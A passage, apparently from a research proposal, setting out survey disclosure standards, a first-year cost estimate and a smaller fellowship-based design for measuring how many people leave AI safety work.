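Survey researchers have 30 days after a request to explain how they recruited and maintained a panel, how many people it lost, and what happened to each group of invitations, so that others can calculate response rates. They may withhold the dataset for up to a year.

Researchers who recruit through an open link may report a margin of error only if they explain the model behind it. Otherwise, they must state that the sample wasn't random and how that may affect the conclusions. Answers that an AI system generates in place of people don't count as a survey under AAPOR's definitions.

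A report on AI safety should also state which version of the task list it used, how many leavers were on the original list and how many of them answered, and the results with and without the follow-up.

### What it would cost

The main expense is people's time. These are rough assumptions for the first year, with work priced at $60 an hour:

| Task | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and matching 1,600 people | 10 minutes each | $16,000 |
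| Looking up the jobs of the 400 in the sample | 15 minutes each | $6,000 |
| Reaching 40 silent people | 5 hours each | $12,000 |
| Paying up to 280 people for the yearly survey | $50 each | $14,000 |
| Paying them for three short checks | $10 a check | $8,400 |

The total is about $56,000. Designing the questionnaire, sampling the applicants, hiring a survey organisation and analysing the answers could easily double or triple that. Later years would cost less because the list would only need updating.

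A team of one or two people could start with the records of a single fellowship. Suppose 150 people entered it in 2024 and 2025. The team looks up all 150 and sends them five questions: what they do now, how many hours they spend on the listed tasks, whether they have ever stopped, why they stopped, and how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. If 90 answer, the team picks 20 of the other 60 at random and phones them. If 15% of the 90 and 45% of the 20 have left, the estimate is again 27%. The margin is about 7 points, nearly the same as in the larger study, because the team invited the whole cohort and only the choice of the 20 was random.

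This version would take a few weeks and cost perhaps $10,000. Its results would apply only to people who entered that fellowship. But if several fellowships used the same five questions and the same definition of leaving, a later team could combine their cohorts and use grant records and old staff pages to add people who never did a fellowship.
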